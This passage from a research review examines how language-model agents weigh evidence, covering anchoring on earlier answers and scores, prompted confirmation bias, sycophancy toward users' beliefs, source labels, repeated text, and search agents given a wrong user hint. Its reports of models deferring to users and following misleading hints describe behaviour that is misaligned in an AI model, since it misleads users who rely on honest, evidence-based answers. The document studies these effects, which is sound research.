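A value below zero means the predictions were worse than guessing the average change. The hidden anchor therefore clearly helped with only one of the three models. The anchors had about the same estimated strength in all three models, but Llama's were much further from its first answers. The sample has only ten cases, and Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that they inferred the anchors from the models' answers rather than finding them inside the models.

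Agents could also leave the starting range by reinforcing one another. Suppose two diseases are equally likely beforehand, and two doctors with independent evidence each put 60% on the first. Their combined evidence supports a probability of 69%. Copies of one model reading the same symptoms have no independent evidence, so agreement should barely change their confidence. If they treat agreement as new evidence anyway, their confidence will rise even without a hidden anchor. A control in which each copy sees only its own earlier answer would help distinguish reinforcement from a hidden anchor.

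Either way, Llama's first answer is a poor predictor of its final one, even when nobody has assigned it an opinion. This is a problem for any method that treats the first observed opinion as the innate one. The anchor can also be wrong. Llama's groups finished with the right diagnosis in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other two models.

### Agents with instructions to be biased

Researchers who simulate public opinion often want agents to disagree for longer than they naturally do, so they prompt the agents to be stubborn. Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-3.5 in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*. Ten agents with different personas exchanged tweets about 15 claims known to be true or false, such as that global warming is a hoax. The agents' initial opinions were evenly spread from −2 to 2.

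Some agents had no instruction about bias. Others had a weak instruction to be "more likely" to believe information that agreed with their beliefs, or a strong one to "completely dismiss information that contradicts your beliefs". The researchers worded each topic both as a true claim and as a false one. In the table, spread is the standard deviation of the agents' final opinions. Their initial opinions had a standard deviation of 1.49.

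| Instruction | False claim: average | False claim: spread | True claim: average | True claim: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.33 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Weak bias | −0.96 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Strong bias | −0.90 | 1.24 | −0.10 | 1.52 |

Without an instruction, the agents moved towards the truth and towards one another, whatever their personas. The two wordings allow a rough split of this drift into two parts, since a pull of about 0.9 towards the truth plus a lean of 0.4 towards *disagreeing* would produce both averages. Cau and colleagues' agents leaned towards agreeing instead, so a correction for agreement measured in one model may worsen the bias in another.

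The agents also drifted towards the truth when Chuang and colleagues asked them for their opinions repeatedly without letting them talk to each other. Selective weighing of other agents' tweets can't explain that drift. But the agents did not always abandon their starting opinions. When all ten began by firmly denying that global warming is real, their average opinion rose only from −2 to −1.2.

Chuang and colleagues conclude that confirmation bias leads to fragmentation, as it does in many mathematical models. But under the strong instruction, the final spread of opinions is close to the starting one, and for false claims it is slightly smaller. The instruction mostly stopped agents from converging rather than driving them further apart, so this is not attitude polarization.

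It also isn't evidence that language models have a confirmation bias by default. An agent that dismisses contrary tweets after being told to is following instructions, and the same model might dismiss agreeable ones if the prompt asked for that. If anything, the comparison is evidence against a default bias. The strong instruction roughly doubled the final spread, so agents without it can't have been dismissing contrary tweets to the same degree. They could still have had a milder bias in favour of the model's trained-in view, which would be hard to detect because it would speed up the drift towards the truth.

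*LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* goes further to counter this drift. It simulates Irish opinion on immigration with 100 agents, each given an ideology, a level of openness and a resistance to change. It prompts them to shift their stance only gradually, and a formula updates their attitudes after each day's posts. This design can help researchers study what would follow if people behaved this way, but any stubbornness in the results comes from the designer's choices.

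Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues varied how stubborn their agents were supposed to be and found that personas can affect how much an agent changes its opinion. Their prompts described how an agent should respond to disagreement, whereas Probine and colleagues assigned only a stance. An assigned opinion may need such instructions to work as an anchor, but nobody has compared the two kinds of prompt on the same model and topic.

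### Earlier scores in the context

Kumaran and colleagues found that a model can stick to its own earlier answer while that answer remains visible, but other people's earlier verdicts can also anchor it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In some runs, they told the models that the text was a revision and gave a randomly chosen "prior score" below 4. Seven of the eight models then gave lower grades on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell by 0.71 and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed.

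If the earlier score worked like an innate opinion, the grade should be a weighted average of that score and the grade the model would otherwise give. GPT-4.1 fit this almost exactly on one summary. Its average grade dropped from 4.25 to 3.82, and each extra point in the earlier score raised the grade by 0.27. A constant weight of about a quarter on the earlier score explains both numbers.

On a piece of creative writing, the same model's average grade dropped from 5.00 to 4.36 when it was given an earlier low score. A score of 1.0 had about the same effect as one of 3.9, whereas in a weighted average it would have moved the grade 3.6 times as far. The effect seems to have depended on the presence of a low score rather than its size. Part of the drop may have come from the word "revision", since mentioning a revision without any score lowered the average to 4.80.

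The effect also occurs with category labels. Kapetanovic and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 real marketing messages to check against rules on prohibited content, along with a wrong label from an earlier check. GPT-4.1 classified 167 messages correctly without the label, but switched to the wrong label on 10% of them when it was included. A warning to ignore earlier scores kept accuracy steady on this task but did not reduce the overall drop in grades for the summary.

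An earlier score or answer can anchor a language model only while it remains in the context. An innate opinion in the formal models applies at every step, so a researcher can distinguish the two by deleting the earlier score or answer and asking the language model again. The difference may not matter much in a long conversation that nobody edits.

### Confirming what the user believes

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. It can look just like confirmation bias, except that it favors the user's belief rather than the model's. The two are easy to confuse when the user and the model hold the same belief, because either one would then lead the model to discount a contrary document.

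In the earlier example with two opposed studies, the assistant held an opinion of 0.8 and the linear rule measured each study's distance from that opinion. The favourable study got a weight of 0.36 and the contrary one 0.24, and the assistant moved to 0.68. If the rule instead measures distance from the user's opinion, and that opinion is 0.1, the weights become 0.22 and 0.38. The study that contradicts the assistant then counts for more, and the assistant moves to 0.54. The two versions would give identical answers if the user's opinion were also 0.8.

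The user's opinion could also shift the model's answer directly, without affecting how the model weighs the studies. To measure this direct effect, an experimenter can state the user's opinion without providing any documents. Any additional effect on how the model weighs the studies should appear only when the documents are added.

In 2025, Kim and Torr measured a related effect they call input confirmation bias. They reworded questions about common misconceptions, such as whether the flavouring MSG is harmful in small doses, to imply an answer. One version asked which health risks scientists had proved, and another asked which studies confirmed that MSG was safe. The models' factual accuracy changed substantially with the wording.

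One-sided answers to loaded questions are a serious problem for users who don't realise their question is loaded, but they aren't a clean measure of deference to users' beliefs. Someone who asks for evidence that MSG is harmful has requested a one-sided answer, and may be a sceptic preparing for a debate. Kim and Torr accept that such answers are sometimes appropriate. A cleaner test would keep the question neutral and vary only a separate sentence about what the user thinks.

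To correct the effect, they compared a model's internal activity on pairs of questions that leaned in opposite directions, and used the average difference to push its answers one way or the other. The strength of push needed to cancel the lean varied from question to question, so they combined the outputs from several strengths. If sycophancy in general varies as much, one fixed weight for "the user's opinion" will describe it badly.

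In Kawada and Kellis's 2026 experiments, models discounted their own priors even more for a tool's output than for a user's suggestion. This is some evidence against a special deference to users. Models' readiness to accept a user's wrong answer may be part of a more general tendency to accept whatever is in the context. But the suggestions were answers to maths and logic problems, and models might treat a user's moral or political convictions differently.

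Some deference is also reasonable, and an ideal observer would show it, because a user who reports a symptom or describes their own workplace knows things the model doesn't. Sycophancy is clearest when a model's rating of a study's method changes with the user's opinion, even though the user has said nothing about the study.

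## Source labels, repetition and several sources at once

The linear rule implies that a source's label doesn't affect its weight, and that the effects of several sources add up. Experiments clearly contradict the prediction about labels, while the evidence on adding is mixed. Models do give copies extra influence, but in an experiment that compared one neighbour with five, the five had only about three times as much influence.

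### Equally plausible claims from different sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They gave the models 7,440 pairs of contradictory tables about people, buildings, products and events. The tables in a pair differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and the model had to pick one version. Everything in the tables was fictional, so the models had no reason from training to favour either version. Without source labels, they picked the altered detail 49% to 54% of the time.

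The researchers then attributed each table to a fictional government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user, and measured how much the labels changed the probability of each answer. They showed every pair in both orders because many models favour a table based on its position.

All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one marked "No source available". Eleven preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Overall, governments ranked first, newspapers second, and people and social media users last. Newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers had more influence. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

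The linear rule could match these results only with a separate $\beta$ for each kind of source. But the preferences aren't necessarily a bias, because an ideal observer also gives more weight to a source it has reason to trust, and a civil registry should be more reliable than a stranger on a date of birth. A better test of the models' judgement would include questions on which an individual is the authority. Schuster and colleagues mention a 1951 study in which Americans trusted the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer over the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines.

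Asking a model which source it finds more credible is a poor substitute for this kind of test. Across 195 comparisons, the models' stated preferences matched their behaviour in 139 cases and significantly contradicted it in 38.

Models also have preferences among real sources. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports strong preferences among news outlets, academic venues and online shops, which different models tended to share. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models search for items on a user's behalf. When the better item came from a less-preferred source, the models chose an item from a preferred source about two-thirds of the time, even though it met one requirement fewer. They almost never chose the worse item when the better one came from a preferred source. Supplying missing information about the items weakened the preference,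 so the models had partly used the source as a substitute for that information.

### Repeating a claim

Schuster and colleagues also tested whether two social media users could outweigh one government agency. They arranged the same claim in three ways:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own copy of the table | 33.90 |
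| Two users named above a single table | 6.17 |
| One user's table shown twice | 30.04 |

Showing one user's table twice adds no information, whereas a second user could provide independent evidence. Yet the repeated table had almost as much effect as a second user with a table of their own. Naming the second user without repeating the table had little effect. The models therefore responded mostly to repeated text rather than to the number of sources. Whenever the table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to favouring the social media claim.

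An instruction to judge the sources' credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. The researchers got better results by training Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and adding a prompt about credibility. In conflicts between a government agency and social media users, this combination cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points.

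The models in these experiments had to answer with a single letter and couldn't reason first. Newer models that reason before answering may do better.

### Dividing the same words into more records

A search tool often splits a long document into several pieces before giving it to a model. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) tested whether the splitting itself matters. They took 160 words from one document that supported one side of a question and presented them, in the same order, as either one record or four records of 40 words.

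Splitting one side's text raised the probability of that side's answer by 10 to 33 percentage points in four small models. When the 160 words came from four separate sources, merging them into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points.

Extra records also bring extra headings and identifiers, which could affect the answer. A control experiment gave both versions six slots and the same number of tokens, and varied only whether the text filled one slot or four. The effect went in the same direction in all 16 comparisons but was only 0.6 to 13 points, and four of the estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero. Much of the original effect probably came from the headings.

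The pattern was less regular with texts about 48 pairs of fictional products. In one set, four records restated a single marketing brief in different genres. In the other, four records reported independent findings from a laboratory, a test panel, an endurance test and service data. The table shows how much more influence the text had in four slots than in one.

| Model | One brief, restated four times | Four independent findings |
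|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.5 | −4.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | +9.7 | +5.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | +27.4 | +15.7 |
| Mistral-7B | −4.4 | +3.0 |

In three of the four models, separating the restatements raised their influence more on average than separating the independent findings did, which is the opposite of what should happen. But the effect depended heavily on order, which the averages don't show. For Qwen3-8B, separating the independent findings raised their influence by 41 points in one order and lowered it by 50 in the reverse order.

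Other researchers have also found that position matters, but the linear rule has no term for it. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B summarised documents about different things with the same name, and the first document accounted for 69% of the documents' measured influence on the summary.

Nobody told the models which records shared a source, so they could reasonably have treated separate records as weak evidence of separate sources. That reasoning is much weaker for exact copies, yet Liu and colleagues found that showing four copies of a text instead of one shifted answers by 9 to 52 points across six models. In tests on 1,635 controversial questions, Naphade (2026, *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*) found that paraphrases of one argument can persuade models more than distinct, independent support.

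### The same evidence as a list and as a summary

In the coin-toss experiments described earlier, Li and colleagues also showed models a one-line summary of the 64 old tosses, with the number of heads and tails. The models gave the summary as much weight as 9 to 151 new tosses, compared with 20 to 53 for the full list. Since the list and the summary support the same estimate, distance can't explain the difference.

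To get these figures, the researchers added $m$ new tosses and fitted how strongly the model's final estimate depended on the share of heads in the old tosses ($a$) and in the new ones ($S$). The old evidence is then worth

$$w=m\,\frac{a}{S}$$

new tosses. An ideal observer's $w$ is 64, whichever form the evidence takes.

The answers also depended on whether the question was about the number of heads expected in the next 100 tosses or the probability of heads on the next toss, although both should imply the same probability.

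| Model | List, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | List, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

On one question, most of these models gave the summary far too much weight, but the largest gave it far too little. The smallest models in the study barely used the stated number of tosses. When a summary reported 64 tosses instead of 8, they multiplied its weight by only 0.7 to 3.5, when they should have multiplied it by 8.

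Line breaks also affected the result. In a test where predictions were read directly from token probabilities, 16 new tosses had no effect on Llama 3.1 8B's predictions when they continued the line of old ones, but changed them when they started a new line. Splitting a document into more records has a similar effect.

The strongest proprietary models were more consistent. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the list and the summary a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 55% to 73% of the list's weight. Claude always reasoned before answering, a step that had also corrected the weights in open models.

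### Changing a neighbour's opinion

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measured influence by asking a model for an opinion from 0 to 100 after showing it a neighbour's opinion. Yang repeated this with different neighbour opinions on the same scale and fitted a straight line to the model's answers. The slope, called the coupling gain, is 0 if the model ignores the neighbour and 1 if it adopts the neighbour's opinion.

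| Model | One neighbour, number | One neighbour, written argument | Five neighbours, numbers | Group, written arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 0.27 | – | 0.01 or less |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | – | – | 0.01 or less |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | – | – | 0.01 or less |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | – | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The gains in the first column have 95% confidence intervals less than 0.025 wide, and they stayed the same when Yang reworded the prompt. They also hardly changed when the number wasn't attributed to anyone. DeepSeek's gain was 0.47 with a neighbour's number and 0.50 with an impersonal one, and Claude's was 0.11 and 0.09. Yang concludes that the gain measures a response to evidence in general rather than to other people. Some of the gain may also be anchoring, because an impersonal number is weak evidence for an opinion.

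This may still be compatible with the strong effect of labels in Schuster and colleagues' experiments. A nameless neighbour has no particular authority, so removing the neighbour may not remove any reason to trust the number.

A single slope can't show whether a source's weight falls with distance. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of the scale and follows the linear rule with $\beta=\gamma=0.2$, the strongest bias the rule allows. A straight line fitted to its answers would still explain 98% of the variation, with a slope of about 0.125. The gains are compatible with either a constant weight or a falling one.

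Yang also gave each model a strong opinion and a hostile neighbour. All five models moved towards the neighbour's opinion or kept their own. Some persona agents in another study moved away from opposing posts, but their prompt had described that reaction. In Yang's larger simulations, two communities with opposite opinions closed about half the gap between them by default. When the prompt told agents to show confirmation bias, the gap stayed roughly the same, at 102% to 109% of its original size.

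### Groups that ignore their starting opinions

The same neighbours can have very different effects depending on the topic. Yang ran groups of agents from various starting opinions and compared each group's final average $m^*$ with its starting average $m_0$, using

$$m^*=(1-\kappa)\,m_0+\kappa\,p$$

where $p$ is the model's own view and $\kappa$ is the pull of that view. If $\kappa$ is 0, the group settles at its starting average. If $\kappa$ is 1, it always ends at the model's own view.

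On remote work, social media, nuclear power and the safety of genetically modified food, the four models tested stayed within about 1.5 points of the starting average. On settled facts, some of them moved a long way:

| Claim | DeepSeek | Claude | GPT-5.5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

Claude's groups started at an average of about 48 on the flat-earth claim and ended close to 2, the answer Claude gives alone. To check whether this happened because the answer was near the end of the scale, Yang used facts with answers nearer the middle, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water (71). Qwen's groups ended near 71 whether they started at 15 or 90. The Claude and GPT-5.5 groups did nearly the same, while the DeepSeek and Gemini groups stayed near their starting average.

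Gemini surely has a default answer to whether the Earth is flat, so its agents were probably following the opinions the experiment assigned them. A model's default answer may therefore affect a group only if the model stops following its assigned role.

Yang presents these results as a correction to Chuang and colleagues, who attributed their agents' convergence to an inherent bias towards accuracy. In Yang's groups, agreement on debatable topics came from averaging, and agents moved towards the truth only on settled facts and only with some models. But Yang used newer models than Chuang and colleagues, who used GPT-3.5, so Yang's results can't show what caused the original convergence.

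### Whether the influence of several sources adds up

Under the linear rule, an agent at its innate opinion that reads $m$ documents at the same distance $d$ moves by

$$m\,(\beta-\gamma d)\,d$$

so five documents move it five times as far as one, provided their total weight stays below 1. If every model followed this rule, a model that was easy for one source to sway would also be easy for five. Ranking models by their response to one source would give the same order as ranking them by their response to a group.

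Yang extends this argument to any rule in which an agent responds to a weighted sum of its neighbours' opinions, as long as no weight is negative and a higher sum always raises the agent's opinion. Adding neighbours who agree can then only increase their influence or, if the rule averages them, leave it unchanged. A model that responds to one neighbour must therefore also respond to five who agree, and the influence of one neighbour shouldn't be negatively associated with the influence of five across models.

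With numbers, group influence did grow. Claude's gain rose from 0.15 with one neighbour to 0.42 with five, and GPT-5.5's rose from 0.18 to 0.67. Simple addition predicts 0.75 and 0.90. A better guess is a weighted average that includes the model's own opinion. If each neighbour has weight $w$ and the model's own opinion has weight 1, the gain from $m$ neighbours is

$$\frac{mw}{1+mw}$$

Fitting $w$ to the single-neighbour gains predicts 0.47 for Claude, which is fairly close, and 0.52 for GPT-5.5, which is too low.

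With written arguments, the order of the models tended to reverse. DeepSeek had the highest gain from a single number but barely responded to a group's arguments, while Claude and GPT-5.5 had the lowest gains from a single number and responded most strongly to the group. Across 15 models, the rank correlation between the two kinds of influence was −0.48.

This evidence against adding is only suggestive. With 15 models, a correlation this strong would occur about 7% of the time even if the two kinds of influence were unrelated. The open models' single gains all lie between 0.25 and 0.34, so much of the ranking depends on small differences. The comparison also changes both the number of sources and the format, because the single neighbour gave a number and the group gave written arguments.

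Yang's proof is also weaker than it seems, because it assumes that every model combines its neighbours in the same way. A model with a gain of 0.4 for one neighbour that averages its neighbours still has a total gain of 0.4 with five. A model with a gain of 0.1 for one neighbour that adds them up has a total gain of 0.5 with five. Both follow additive rules, but the second model responds less than the first to one neighbour and more to five.

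DeepSeek's results are a better counterexample than the correlation. One written argument had a gain of 0.27, but a group's arguments had almost no effect. Yang suggests that models may respond differently to a consensus than to separate opinions, a difference an additive rule can't represent.

A model's response to one neighbour poorly predicts its behaviour in a group. The two models that responded to group arguments reached near-agreement in six-agent discussions, while the three that didn't stayed far apart. Across 16 models, those that responded more strongly to a group's arguments tended to have a smaller final spread of opinions (correlation −0.70, $p=0.008$).

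Other experiments suggest that extra sources have diminishing returns. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, chose questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, then showed it other agents giving the same wrong answer. On the facts the model knew least securely, one dissenting agent cut accuracy to 76%, but ten cut it only to 60%. The effects of the sources could still be additive, because the first agent may have changed all the answers that were easy to change, leaving only those that needed much more opposing evidence.

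Xu and colleagues also found that agents became much more accurate when one member of an otherwise unanimous group gave the right answer. They compare this to Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which a single ally helped people resist a majority. An additive rule also predicts some recovery, because the group now has one fewer wrong answer and one more right one. The recovery is evidence against an additive rule only if it is larger than the effect of replacing a wrong answer with a right one in an already divided group.

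Kawada and Kellis report that evidence presented in sequence has less effect than the sum of its parts. Their formula shows why. If a model keeps only a fraction $k$ of its existing log odds whenever new evidence arrives, two equal pushes of size $\phi$ have a combined effect of

$$k\phi+\phi=(1+k)\,\phi$$

With $k=0.4$, the total is $1.4\phi$ instead of $2\phi$, and the later push counts 2.5 times as much as the earlier one. Naphade and Yang, Liu and colleagues found the opposite, a preference for early documents. The difference may depend on whether documents arrive together or in separate steps.

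### How much copies should count

Suppose the assistant with an opinion of 0.8 reads one favourable study and several copies of a contrary one. Let $\beta=0.15$ and $\gamma=0.05$, so that the weights leave room for more documents. The favourable study gets a weight of 0.14 and raises the opinion by 0.028. Each copy of the contrary study gets a weight of 0.11 and lowers it by 0.088. The table compares this with Bayes' rule for studies that are right 80% of the time.

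| Copies of the contrary study | Linear rule, every copy counted | Linear rule, copies recognised | Bayes' rule, every copy counted | Bayes' rule, copies recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

Under the linear rule, five copies of a study are enough to move the assistant from support to opposition. A reader who recognises the copies counts the study only once. A Bayesian reasoner that mistakes the copies for independent studies ends up even more wrong than one using the linear rule, because it multiplies the odds again for each copy.

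Many real reports fall between exact copies and independent evidence. Two newspapers might cover the same study, for example, but each check some of the facts. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how much three agreeing reports from one source should count if each report is right 65% of the time. Their answer depends on how strongly the reports tend to be right or wrong together:

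| Correlation between reports | Number of independent reports they are worth | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | a factor of 6.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | a factor of 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | a factor of 2.2 |
| 1 | 1.00 | a factor of 1.9 |

They then gave four models these kinds of reports, along with all the numbers needed to calculate the correct probability, and in some runs added an instruction to count each source only once. With independent reports, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, which raised their average squared error by 0.044. Following the instruction exactly produces almost exactly that much error, so their answers without it must have been nearly perfect. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when reports were independent and more accurate when they were exact copies.

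The strongest models can therefore combine reports correctly when they are told in the prompt how the reports are related. Outside an experiment, they usually have to work out that relationship themselves. Liu and colleagues prove that no method can always do this from the text alone, because the same words could come from one source or several. Shao and colleagues, discussing *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), note that even a model that recognises a shared source may not use that fact. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) similarly reports that six models reliably spotted fabricated statistics in isolation but treated them as valid when combining several sources.

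Agents that run on the same model raise a similar problem, because their agreement isn't independent evidence. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had 25 agents with different personas discuss contested topics, and compared each group with the same agents working alone. The agents' opinions became more alike even when they worked alone, but the groups ended with less varied opinions in 98 of 108 comparisons. The groups also became more extreme instead of compromising. These results are consistent with agents treating one another's agreement as new evidence, although the models were small and some personas included an instruction to show confirmation bias.

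Removing copies before a model reads them can also make it accept fewer true claims. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested language models that judge whether news reports are true. With real articles, Llama 3.2 became much better at rejecting copied lies once the copies were removed, but it accepted 10 percentage points fewer true claims, because repetition had been persuading it of those too. Copies can also be hard to detect. A text-similarity detector never recognised an article that a language model had rewritten. Asking whether each report added new names or quotations caught most of one model's rewrites, but only 17% of natural articles derived from the same source.

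## How agents choose which evidence to look at

In most experiments so far, researchers chose what the model read. An agent with a search tool chooses its own sources and leaves a record of its queries, the results they returned, the pages it opened and its answer. The linear rule of Mao and colleagues uses a single slope, $\gamma$, for both selective exposure (a preference for sources that agree with one's view) and the discounting of contrary sources. Researchers can use a search agent's record to check whether the two occur together, and in the most detailed experiment so far they mostly didn't.

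### A fair reader with one-sided queries

Suppose the assistant that holds an opinion of 0.8 on the four-day week can search a library with equally many pages for and against. It opens ten pages and gives each an equal weight of 3% in its next opinion, leaving 70% for its innate opinion. But its queries reflect its opinion ("benefits of a four-day week"), so seven of the ten pages support the claim. Its next opinion is 0.7 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.03 = 0.77. With five pages from each side, it would have been 0.71.

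A researcher knows that the library is balanced but sees only the answers. The researcher fits the linear rule with one source at 1 and one at 0. The table shows this fit for five innate opinions. The agent opens one more supporting page for every 0.15 that its opinion rises.

| Innate opinion | Supporting pages out of ten | Next opinion | Next opinion after five pages from each side | Linear rule, $\beta=0.25$, $\gamma=0.2$ |
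|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3 | 0.230 | 0.290 | 0.230 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 0.365 | 0.395 | 0.365 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.65 | 6 | 0.635 | 0.605 | 0.635 |
| 0.80 | 7 | 0.770 | 0.710 | 0.770 |

The rule fits perfectly, even though the agent gave every page the same weight. For the agent at 0.8, the fitted weights are 0.21 for the favourable source and 0.09 for the contrary one, so the researcher would wrongly report that the agent gives contrary evidence less than half the weight of agreeing evidence. If the agent's queries had returned only supporting pages, its opinion would have risen to 0.86 and the contrary source's fitted weight would have been zero.

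More answers of this kind can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same number at every starting point. The list of opened pages shows which explanation is right, since 0.21 divided by seven pages and 0.09 divided by three both equal 0.03 per page. Without that list, the researcher could give the agent five pages from each side. A fair reader would then end at 0.71 and a biased one at 0.77.

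An auditor can also correct for a one-sided search. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the opened documents as a biased sample and weights each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. In the example, each page the agent opened had a 70% chance of being a supporting one. Dividing the seven supporting pages by 0.7 and the three contrary pages by 0.3 gives ten for each side, which recovers the balance of the library. If the agent could never have opened a contrary page, this correction fails and the method instead gives a range for the library's average position, which here would be 0.5 to 1.

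One study tested a correction method on a public research agent with 36 questions, ranking the same documents with either the supporting or the opposing ones first. After two documents, the average stance of what the agent had read differed by 0.58 between the two rankings, on a scale from −1 to 1. The corrected estimate differed by only 0.07. However, part of the method predicts every document's stance in advance, and those predictions alone were nearly as accurate as the full correction (an average error of 0.240, compared with 0.229). The test is therefore better evidence of how much the ranking matters than of how much the full correction helps. Each pair of runs began with the same query, but by the fourth search the queries differed in 64% of the pairs.

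### A wrong hint before the search

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, recorded each step separately. To test for confirmation bias, they built 200 small fictional libraries and asked agents, for example, who wrote the invented Tannerholt Meridian Tables. In each library, three short firsthand records from the time named the correct author, three short later documents named someone else, and the rest were irrelevant. Agents could make up to eight tool calls. One tool searched by keyword and returned up to three titles with snippets, and the other opened a document in full.

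In the control runs, agents received only the question. In the main condition, the user added that they believed the answer was the wrong author but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. The table compares the two conditions in the same libraries:

- "Accuracy lost" is the percentage of correct answers without the hint minus the percentage with it.
- "Found less" is the same difference for runs in which at least one document naming the correct author appeared in the search results.
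- "Opened less" is the difference for runs in which the agent opened at least one such document.
- "Followed hint after opening" covers only the hinted runs in which the agent opened one. It is the percentage that gave a wrong answer containing the hinted name, with the number of runs in brackets.

The first three columns are in percentage points, and a negative number means an increase.

| Model | Accuracy lost | Found less | Opened less | Followed hint after opening |
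|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% (41) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% (66) |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% (51) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% (135) |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% (146) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% (148) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0% (150) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 1% (156) |
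| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 0% (154) |

The first six models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy, but Xiao and Yu detected no effect on the last three. They excluded a tenth model, Claude Fable 5, because it returned empty responses in 63 of the 200 control runs and 31 of the 200 hinted runs. A difference that large could have distorted the comparison in either direction.

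The models that avoided contrary documents seemed to discount them less after opening them. If one slope governed both choosing and weighing, they would have discounted them more. The two GPT-5.6 models often failed to find contrary documents, but rarely followed the hint when they opened one. Qwen3-Next usually had the right documents in its search results but didn't open them. GLM-5, Haiku and MiniMax opened contrary documents almost as often as they did without a hint, and followed the hint much more. Without a hint, those three gave the same wrong name after opening such a document in 1%, 5% and 23% of runs. The last column is weaker evidence than the others because the runs in which a model opened a contrary document may differ from the rest.

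The search tool probably exaggerated the GPT-5.6 results. The hinted name appeared in 14% of Luna's queries without the hint and 79% with it. The tool matches keywords, so a query with that name tends to return documents that contain it. The share of Luna's result pages that leaned towards the wrong author rose from 40% to 84% with the hint. Luna may have been looking for support, or it may have copied the name it was supposed to check.

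The hint also wasn't the model's own belief, so trust in the user or sycophancy could produce the same results. A correct hint generally raised accuracy, by up to 30.5 points for Luna. Some runs instead asked the agent to state its own hypothesis before searching, which is closer to confirmation bias. This had a detectable effect only on GLM-5, whose accuracy improved by 9.5 points. But a model has little basis for a guess about an invented book, so those hypotheses may have been too vague to cause bias.

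In two other experiments in the same paper, Xiao and Yu changed what an agent encountered first. In one, they swapped the order of two conflicting documents on the first page of search results. Putting the document with the wrong answer first raised the rate of wrong answers by 8 to 66 percentage points in the nine models with reliable data. When they put all the evidence in the prompt, order had a detectable effect only on Qwen3-Next, where it was 7.5 points. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because those agents got the full texts without having to open them. But Claude Opus 5, which showed a 26-point effect when searching, never chose the wrong answer in the 58 runs where the wrong document was listed first and it opened the correct one.

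The other experiment gave agents a record of ten search steps that led to a dead end. Qwen3-Next changed direction in 23.5% of runs after this record, compared with 87% after an equally long record of neutral searches. Seven other models also changed direction less often after the dead-end record, by 4 to 17 percentage points. Attributing the steps to another assistant made no detectable difference, although a similar change of label had removed the influence of an earlier answer in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments.

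### Instructions to look at the other side

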